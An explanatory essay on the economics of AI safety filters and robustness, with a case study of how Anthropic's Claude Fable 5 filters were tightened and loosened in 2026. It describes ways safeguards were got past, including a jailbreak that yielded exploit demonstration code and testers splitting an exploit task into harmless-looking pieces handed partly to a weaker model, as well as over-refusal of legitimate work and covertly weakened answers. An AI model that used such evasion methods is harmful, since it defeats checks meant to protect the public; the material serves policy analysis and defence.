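A developer would choose one of the best robust models, not an average one. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on unaltered images, but it classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly. If every error costs the developer the same, the robust model breaks even when attackers alter about 7% of images.

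How much accuracy a developer should give up depends on how often attackers alter images and how much the resulting errors cost. Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium, and suggests that two points may be acceptable while ten may make a model unusable. With R at 53.44%, however, a ten-point loss is worth accepting if attackers alter 0.2% of images and each error they cause costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. A two-point loss is too much if attackers alter 3% of images and all errors cost the same.

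The rule leaves out the cost of training and running the robust model. It also assumes that attackers stay within the limit used to measure R and get one try each. Suppose an attacker can submit five different images and needs only one error. If the results are independent, a model with 53.44% robust accuracy will fail at least once about 96% of the time, so the defence will prevent little harm however common attacks are.

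The rule can also overstate the harm from an attack, because robust accuracy counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of someone trying to enter a secure building by fooling a face recognition system. The intruder gains nothing if the system mistakes them for someone else who isn't allowed in. A developer should therefore measure how often attackers can cause the errors that help them.

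### Deciding when a filter should block

A filter that estimates the probability p that a request is harmful can use a similar rule. Let C be the cost of refusing a harmless request, L the harm from answering a harmful one, and s the share of that harm that the developer bears. Blocking costs the developer (1 − p)C on average, and answering costs psL. The developer does better by blocking when:

p > C / (C + sL)

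At this threshold, the developer accepts sL / C wrongful refusals for each harmful request stopped. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the developer $1 in lost business, and answering a fraudster's request causes $10,000 of harm:

| Share of the harm the developer bears (s) | Block when p is above | Wrongful refusals accepted per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
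| 0.01% | 50% | 1 |

A developer that bears only a small share of the harm will block too little. Suppose a million requests each have a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and that answering them all causes $50 million of harm while blocking them all costs $995,000. A developer that bears 1% of the harm loses $500,000 by answering, so it saves $495,000 by answering them all and leaves other people with $49.5 million of harm.

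If the possible harm is catastrophic, the developer should keep a wide safety margin and block far more harmless traffic. Suppose an attack with a biological weapon would do $10 billion of damage, and answering a harmful request raises the chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm L is then $1 million. A developer that bore all of that harm should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, and accept up to a million wrongful refusals for each harmful request stopped.

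Such a low threshold is hard to apply because a filter's scores are unlikely to be accurate for one-in-a-million risks, so the developer may have to block whole topics instead. The result also depends heavily on the guess of 1 in 10,000. L should include only the harm that the answer adds, so if the attacker could easily get the same help from an open-weight model, L may be close to zero.

A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the developer is worth $10 billion, s cannot be more than 10%, even if the law makes the developer liable for everything.

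### Who pays when security fails

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argues that externalities make computer systems insecure at least as much as technical problems do. He expects problems when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails.

His main example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that liability made the difference, but it fits the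 rule, because American law made s large for the banks.

The same problem affects people whose computers attackers use against someone else. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but not even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed making the networks that carry such attacks pay for them. Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and, according to *Information Security Economics*, proposed a market in vulnerability credits similar to carbon credits.

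Competition can also discourage security. Anderson argues that in markets where customers gather around one product and find it hard to leave, a company may rationally release an insecure product early and fix it later. Time spent on security could let a rival take the market. Safeguards that make a product harder to build on also drive away the outside programmers whose work attracts customers.

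Making developers liable for harm would raise s, but it could also lead to too much blocking, because users bear part of the cost of a wrongful refusal. If the developer bears only a share u of that cost, it will block when:

p > uC / (uC + sL)

If a wrongful refusal costs $1 (C) and answering a harmful request costs $10,000 (L), a developer that counted everyone's costs would block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A developer that bore half the harm but only 1% of the cost of refusals would block at 1 in 500,000. It would accept 50 times as many wrongful refusals as it should for each harmful request stopped. The developer will choose the right threshold only if it bears the same share of both costs. Competition may bring the shares closer together, because frustrated users can leave.

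### A limit on worthwhile spending

The blocking rule applies to one request at a time. A developer must also decide how much to spend on building defences. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied this choice for a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. Let D be the loss the firm expects without extra security, and z the amount it spends. In one of their simplest examples, the total cost is:

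z + D / (1 + αz)

Here α measures how effective the spending is. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at:

z = (√(αD) − 1) / α

If the original expected loss D is $400,000 and α is 0.00001, the firm should spend $100,000, which halves the expected loss to $200,000. Another $100,000 would reduce the loss by only $66,667. The best amount to spend is therefore 25% of D, the highest share this formula can give. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best share stays below 1/e, or about 37%, for two broad families of formulas.

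In the second family, highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect, so the firm may do best to spend nothing on it and protect moderately vulnerable information instead. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of part of a business. So many people may know about the sale that preventing leaks costs too much.

The model includes only the firm's own loss, so externalities also reduce spending here. If outsiders bore half of the $400,000 loss, the firm's best spending would fall from $100,000 to about $41,400. If they bore three-quarters, its best spending would be zero.

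The 37% limit does not always hold. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) gives a formula that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition about smoothness raises the figure to nearly 100%. The paper's examples involve defences that can remove a threat almost entirely. If $95,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000, and spending less would reduce the loss only in proportion, the firm should spend the full $95,000. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that other mathematicians have extended the 37% limit to many more formulas, but a developer still has to know which formula describes its defences to tell whether the limit applies.

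Several of the model's assumptions also fit AI developers poorly. Gordon and Loeb assume that new security has no fixed costs, but a safety classifier can be expensive to build before it stops anything. They treat the probability of an attack as fixed, although a stronger defence may send attackers elsewhere. They also assume that the firm cares only about its average loss, and they exclude catastrophes for that reason. A developer therefore cannot use the 37% limit to decide how much to spend on preventing people from using its AI model to make weapons.

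Some defensive work also achieves very little for the effort. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson gives 100,000, but his rates imply 10,000). Despite doing 10,000 times as much work, the defender has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. An improvement that removes many bugs at once would raise that chance. For an AI developer, the example suggests that patching jailbreaks one by one may achieve much less than a defence that stops a whole class of them.

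### Protection that costs users more than it saves

Some security measures cost the developer little because users do the work. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that people act rationally when they ignore much of the security advice they receive, because following it takes everyone effort every day, while only a few people become victims.

Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up the damage. That averages six minutes per user per year. Advice that prevented every such attack would still take more time than it saved if each user spent more than about one second a day following it. Herley estimates that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about 100 times all losses from the fraud. He also notes that banks, not users, absorb most of the direct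 losses.

Small delays add up in the same way. On the invented service with 100 million requests a day, the sentence-by-sentence filter that adds 36 milliseconds to each response would make users wait a total of 1,000 hours a day. At $14.50 an hour, the value Herley gives users' time, that wait is worth $14,500 a day, more than seven times the $2,000 computing cost of the invented 1% filter.

This total may exaggerate the cost, since nobody can do anything useful with 36 milliseconds. Herley's own calculations have a related weakness, because a minute of someone's spare time may not be worth a minute's pay. Herley also compares the cost of following advice with current losses, which might be higher if people took no precautions. He acknowledges that there is little data on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

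His argument is strongest when the harm is modest and falls on the users themselves, as with a stolen password. It is weaker for a filter that stops someone from using a chatbot to hurt other people. The users who put up with the refusals may get no direct benefit, but society as a whole can still gain more than it loses. Unlike advice, a filter also works on people who would prefer to ignore it.

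### Realistic attackers and actual products

To use either rule, a developer needs a realistic idea of who will attack and how. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study an attack for security reasons should be able to name at least one convincing situation where someone would use it. An attacker who can submit any picture has no reason to keep the change to each pixel within eight levels. If real attackers ignore that limit, R in the first rule describes an attack that seldom happens, and the benefit of the robust model may be much smaller.

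Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, discuss why few criminals are known to have used gradients to attack real products. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods, such as trying random inputs until one works. They studied an exception in Gmail, where a classifier called Magika identifies each attachment's file type and helps send it to the right malware scanner. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they could make Magika misidentify it 90% of the time, and got a malicious PDF past Gmail's checks.

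Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, then tried adversarial training. Training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 reduced it to below 90%. They did not pursue the method further, because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users and a determined attacker could train similar models to practise attacks on.

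The first rule leads to the same decision. With a two-point loss of accuracy, even a classifier that resisted every attack would break even only if attackers had altered about 2% of files, assuming all errors cost the same. If missed malware cost more, that share would be lower. But attackers succeeded nearly every time once they changed more bytes than the training had covered, which is easy because changes to unused parts of a file do not stop malware from working. R is then close to zero, and almost no share of attacks would justify the lost accuracy.

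Google instead deployed a defence that scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. Even a well-resourced attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers stop strengthening the classifier once it is no longer the weakest part of the system. A developer can use this test without knowing q, though it does not show whether the whole system is secure enough.

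Surveys suggest that many organisations have not made this kind of comparison. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems, according to a summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the organisations relied on machine learning services from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so they depended largely on their suppliers' choices about defence. Kakkad and colleagues also cite a study of 72 practitioners who prioritised making their systems work and had little awareness of security threats.

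Kakkad and colleagues found that a background in security was associated with more concern about attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. But they surveyed only 12 people, and the difference between the two backgrounds was sometimes slight. They asked about each background in two ways, and in one of these comparisons the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, on either side of the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

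Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. The amount of defence in an organisation depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. This fits the first rule, that a larger q justifies more defence. But practitioners' prior knowledge of machine learning security affected how they perceived threats, so an organisation that knows little about attacks may underestimate q and defend too little.

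*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training still has the drawbacks Nasr and colleagues encountered, and concludes that no current defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both text and images.

Gmail's classifier is only one product, and companies may use defences that they never publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) considers the view that good defences already exist, but organisations don't use them because they are hard to integrate, reduce performance or add delay and cost. If so, making existing defences cheaper to run and maintain could protect more users than inventing new ones. The paper also warns that when companies keep their defences private, other developers cannot learn which ones work.

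## How users, rivals and governments changed deployed filters

A developer whose filters block harmless requests may lose customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in September 2026 that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November a software engineer complained in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that a safeguard had stopped Claude Code's work after it found a security flaw in the engineer's own product. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

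Two complaints cannot show how many customers a developer loses, but Cui and colleagues found that refusal rates fell as OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within three months, the model's filters became stricter after the US government intervened, then looser after users complained.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted organisations. Anyone can use Fable 5, but classifiers check its conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, software that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface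 (API) gets a refusal instead, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

In April Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, that it had set Fable's filters cautiously so that it could release the model safely and quickly. It later estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The cautious filters therefore allowed earlier access for other users but blocked some requests from users in a few subjects.

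For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
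| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow |

The safety margin covers much of the third category and part of the fourth. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also meant to block everything in the second category, because a hired tester differs from a criminal only in who is asking and with what permission. Security professionals do this work every day, but a false-positive rate doesn't count the times they are blocked, because Anthropic's policy is to block them.

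Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing makes a wide safety margin cheaper. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the developer $1 in lost business, a wrongful fallback costs ten cents because the user still gets an answer, and answering a harmful request costs $10,000. Under the blocking rule, fallback lowers the threshold for intervening from a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm to 1 in 100,000, provided that the weaker model cannot do the same harm.

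In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback to a weaker model. The rate varied widely by subject, because the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the system switched to the weaker model when asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch. The system soon began to answer the same question normally.

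A single fallback can also affect later answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with an Opus model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the filter again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. The filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger it without mentioning the subject.

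Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research teams, conceded in an interview for Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

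### What outside testers measured

Companies that compare AI models had to decide which model they were scoring when Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. Several published figures both ways, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects them.

Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. It counted those answers in Fable 5's score and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI, which runs its own set of tests, calculated one score that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The two scores on its overall index were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%.

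On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The whole difference comes from questions that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Someone using Anthropic's apps would barely notice, because Opus 4.8 answers such questions well, but a company whose software used Fable 5 without a fallback would get no answer to more than a third of the test questions.

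Falling back to a weaker model reduces performance more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on such tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The seven-point gap gives a rough idea of what a user loses when Opus 4.8 takes over. Where the filter diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%.

The evaluators reported that about 35% of tasks were diverted and that Fable 5 passed 22.0% overall, just behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The two Fable 5 figures are slightly inconsistent, because diverting 35% of the tasks would give an overall pass rate of about 21%.

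The figures of 5% of sessions, 8% of tasks and 38% of science questions can all be correct, because a session may contain many requests or only one, and a science test contains far more chemistry and biology than ordinary conversations do. A customer deciding whether to buy access needs the rate for its own kind of work, which none of these averages provides.

Nearly all the blocking came from the filters. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 without the classifiers that serve as filters in production, the model refused 0.01% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59% on the chat site, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version. Anthropic could therefore reduce most of the wrongful blocking by retraining a classifier, without changing Fable 5.

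### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on requests to help build leading language models. Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers would use Fable 5 to build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a model on many computers at once.

At first, Fable 5 answered these requests itself instead of refusing them or passing them to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers worse, for instance by rewriting the prompt or adjusting the model's activations, and did not tell the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card. The 0.03% figure is a share of traffic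 and covers only AI development, so it cannot be compared with the 5% of sessions in which other filters caused a fallback.

The secrecy caused far more anger than the number of affected requests would suggest. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others, increasing the imbalance of power.

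Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the hidden limits appalling. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from his newsletter Interconnects, describes the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its principles. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also defends Anthropic's right to keep rivals from building models with Fable 5, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

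Within two days Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which the company explained why it had hidden the limits. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible filter to find out what gets past it, so it takes time to make one robust enough, whereas a hidden filter can be ready sooner and can be narrower, with very few false positives.

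An attacker who sees every block learns something from each attempt, so visible blocks reduce the cost of the search, F_A. The developer can compensate by blocking a wider range of requests, and an Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives. But a hidden limit also affects users whose requests it leaves alone. If 0.03% of requests get a deliberately weakened answer, an AI researcher whose code fails cannot rule out that theirs was one of them, and checking would take time even when Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake.

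The protest led Anthropic to disclose the restriction but not to drop it, though Willison would have preferred that. Anthropic's help page still lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks among those that Fable 5 hands over.

### The suspension and the new classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it switched both models off for everyone.

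The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified a number of software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

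Anthropic says the bypass gave attackers nothing new and unlocked routine defensive work that the filter blocked only as part of the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It adds that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from The Batch, describes the incident as more serious, with researchers obtaining information about how to carry out a cyberattack.

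Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions. These complaints do not distinguish the effects of the new classifier from those of the original biology filter, which had been almost as strict in June.

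The suspension changed what a bypass could cost Anthropic. The blocking rule weighs the harm from answering a request by the share that the developer bears. A bypass that harms nobody should hardly count under this rule unless a government may respond by stopping sales, in which case it becomes very expensive. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $1 billion, and answering one more borderline request raises the chance of a suspension by one in a billion. The expected cost of answering is $1, the same as the assumed cost of a wrongful refusal. Blocking the request therefore costs the developer no more than answering it, even if answering would certainly cause no harm.

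Anthropic also did more to reassure the government. It promised officials early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. It set up a team to watch around the clock for reported jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks, so that governments could tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. A shared scale could reduce the harm from false alarms, but only if officials accept the ratings.

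### Narrower filters in August and September

On August 7 Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. It had rewritten the list of allowed and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expected users to notice the change mainly in biology lessons, clinical work and everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means.

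Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says that professional biologists and drug developers cannot yet rely on it. The company argues that useful and dangerous research often look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the germ it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, began by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere.

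Anthropic's account suggests that it both improved the classifier and moved the threshold. Moving the threshold could let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it does not compare catch rates before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, was lost.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5's filters also triggered less often, so customers who kept running into Fable 5's safeguards could switch models without leaving Anthropic.

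Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the 85% drop in interventions on medical and biology questions that Axios reported is probably the August reduction announced again. The new reduction was in cybersecurity. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* cites an Anthropic figure that the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards. This figure covers only programming sessions.

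Part of the fall came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the readable text of a program, for any user. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, which are in a form made for computers to run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so this rule separates the two groups better than any purpose a user might state. The filter also blocks honest researchers who study compiled programs.

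Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking than Fable 5. Fable 5.1's filter blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. As a model becomes more capable, L in the blocking rule rises, so a developer needs a more accurate classifier to keep wrongful blocks at the same level.

The looser rules did not make Fable 5.1 noticeably easier to attack in Anthropic's tests. In one test, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts per task, see when the filter had blocked it, and go back and try again. Gray Swan, a security company, also ran an automated attacker that asked for harmful or dual-use information in 200 conversations. It got useful answers in two, both about dual-use subjects.

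But an attack counts as a success in these tests only if Fable 5.1 does something its rules forbid. Gray Swan's attacker got it to identify flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. The new policy permits both, although much the same behaviour had led the government to intervene in June.

In another test, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws, and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers succeeded in four sessions by splitting the task into pieces that looked educational or defensive and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Fable 5.1 received only requests such as how to fix a flaw or write a small utility. A filter could not close this gap without refusing the same requests from programmers doing ordinary work.

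### Verified access

A developer can also reduce wrongful blocks by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to its models, including Mythos, with looser biology filters. Its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work with Opus 5, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos 5.1. These programmes provide the separate signal of authorisation that Campbell proposed.

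Verification lowers the probability that a request from an approved user is harmful. Suppose 10% of the people who ask Fable 5 to write an exploit are criminals. If a programme approves 90% of the honest applicants and wrongly approves 5% of the criminals, only about 0.6% of its members are criminals. A developer that blocks requests with more than a 1% chance of being harmful should refuse this one from the general public and answer it for members.

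Users bear the cost of proving that their work is legitimate. The engineer who moved to GLM 5.3 complained that the cyber programme asks for an identity document, takes several business days, requires applicants to give up any exemption from data retention, and may still reject them. The cost of applying is fixed. If an application takes two hours of work worth $50 an hour, it costs $100, which is 20 cents per task for a security tester who needs help with 500 restricted tasks, but $100 for a programmer with one flaw to fix. The programmer also has to wait for a decision while the flaw remains unfixed.

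Like Campbell and colleagues, the engineer argues that such filters put defenders at a disadvantage because criminals can use models without safeguards. The argument is strong for common flaws that a freely available model can find and exploit, as GLM 5.3 did here. It is weaker for the abilities that Anthropic most wants to restrict, which only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have.

Blocking the engineer's repair was probably a false positive, because Anthropic's policy allows repairs to flaws that have already been identified. But the engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code could be adapted for use against the product. That counts as writing an exploit, which Anthropic blocks on purpose.

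Some defenders can benefit from Mythos 5.1 without this access through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses the model to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Customers get the results but cannot direct the model freely, so Anthropic has less reason to check each person's identity. The product is available to every business on the Enterprise plan, but not to individuals or firms on other plans.

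### Data retention

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers and of people who use the model through other companies. The new policy overrode contracts with many businesses under which Anthropic stored nothing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic gives two reasons for storing conversations. An attacker may spread an attack over many requests that look harmless one at a time, and the company can recognise it only by looking back over them. Stored conversations also help the company find wrongful blocks and correct the filter, so users as a group may get fewer refusals in exchange for less privacy. Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in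 almost all cases.

These promises do not remove the risk for customers with secrets to protect. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, warns that safety monitoring is now closely tied to possible government access. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the tests' secret questions, so the public learned less about how capable the model was.

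In September Anthropic introduced new safeguards for business customers. The company says they protect data as well as not storing it would, while still allowing Anthropic to detect misuse. If they work as described, these customers regain some of the privacy they lost in June. Anthropic bears the cost of building the system, and smaller customers remain under the 30-day rule.

### Other developers

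Understanding AI judged that Anthropic's filters were probably the strictest on any leading model. OpenAI relies more on each account's history, so an honest user with a clean record may get fewer refusals. But an attacker can open a new account with no history, whereas a filter with a wide safety margin applies from the first request.

In FAR.AI's automated search, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much easier to break than the best-protected models from either company. The search did not measure how often each company's filters block harmless requests, so it does not show whether Google's users gained anything in return.

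The US government also turned its attention to OpenAI, which had to let officials preview what its GPT-5.6 models could do before releasing them widely in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The article argues that such reviews need stable, predictable rules so that companies know what standard to meet, and that without them the reviews could leave only a few models on the market. It also predicts that countries that lose access to American models will build their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Anthropic has called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. A common standard would remove one reason to loosen a filter, the fear of losing customers to a rival with fewer safeguards.

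### Why the filters moved

Government pressure changed filters fastest. The export controls took effect at once, and within 18 days Anthropic had built, tested and agreed on a stricter classifier. The first large reduction in biology fallbacks came 59 days after the launch, and the extra blocks on coding lasted about two months before Fable 5.1 reduced them. This difference is partly technical, because a developer can quickly add a classifier for one known technique but needs longer to train a classifier to identify which of many similar requests are harmless.

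Governments and customers also create different incentives, because an official can stop all sales of a model, while dissatisfied customers leave one at a time. Each time users cancel or send work to a rival, they raise C, the cost of a wrongful refusal in the blocking rule. The threat of another suspension raises the cost of letting a harmful request through. Anthropic cannot know which bypass will alarm the government, so it has reason to guard against minor ones too.

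Rivals can lead a company to loosen or tighten its filter. When competing models can already find a particular flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it prevents little harm and drives customers away. Anthropic made the first of these points to the government in June. But a company that releases the most capable model first can't cite rival models, so it must justify its filter by what attackers could do with abilities they cannot get elsewhere.

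It is unclear how much of the later loosening the complaints caused. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, and would probably have improved the classifiers anyway. Axios treats the September changes as an effort to keep customers, at a time when OpenAI was about to release Astra and investors expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing. The effect of the protest over hidden limits is clearer, because Anthropic reversed that decision within two days and said it had been wrong.
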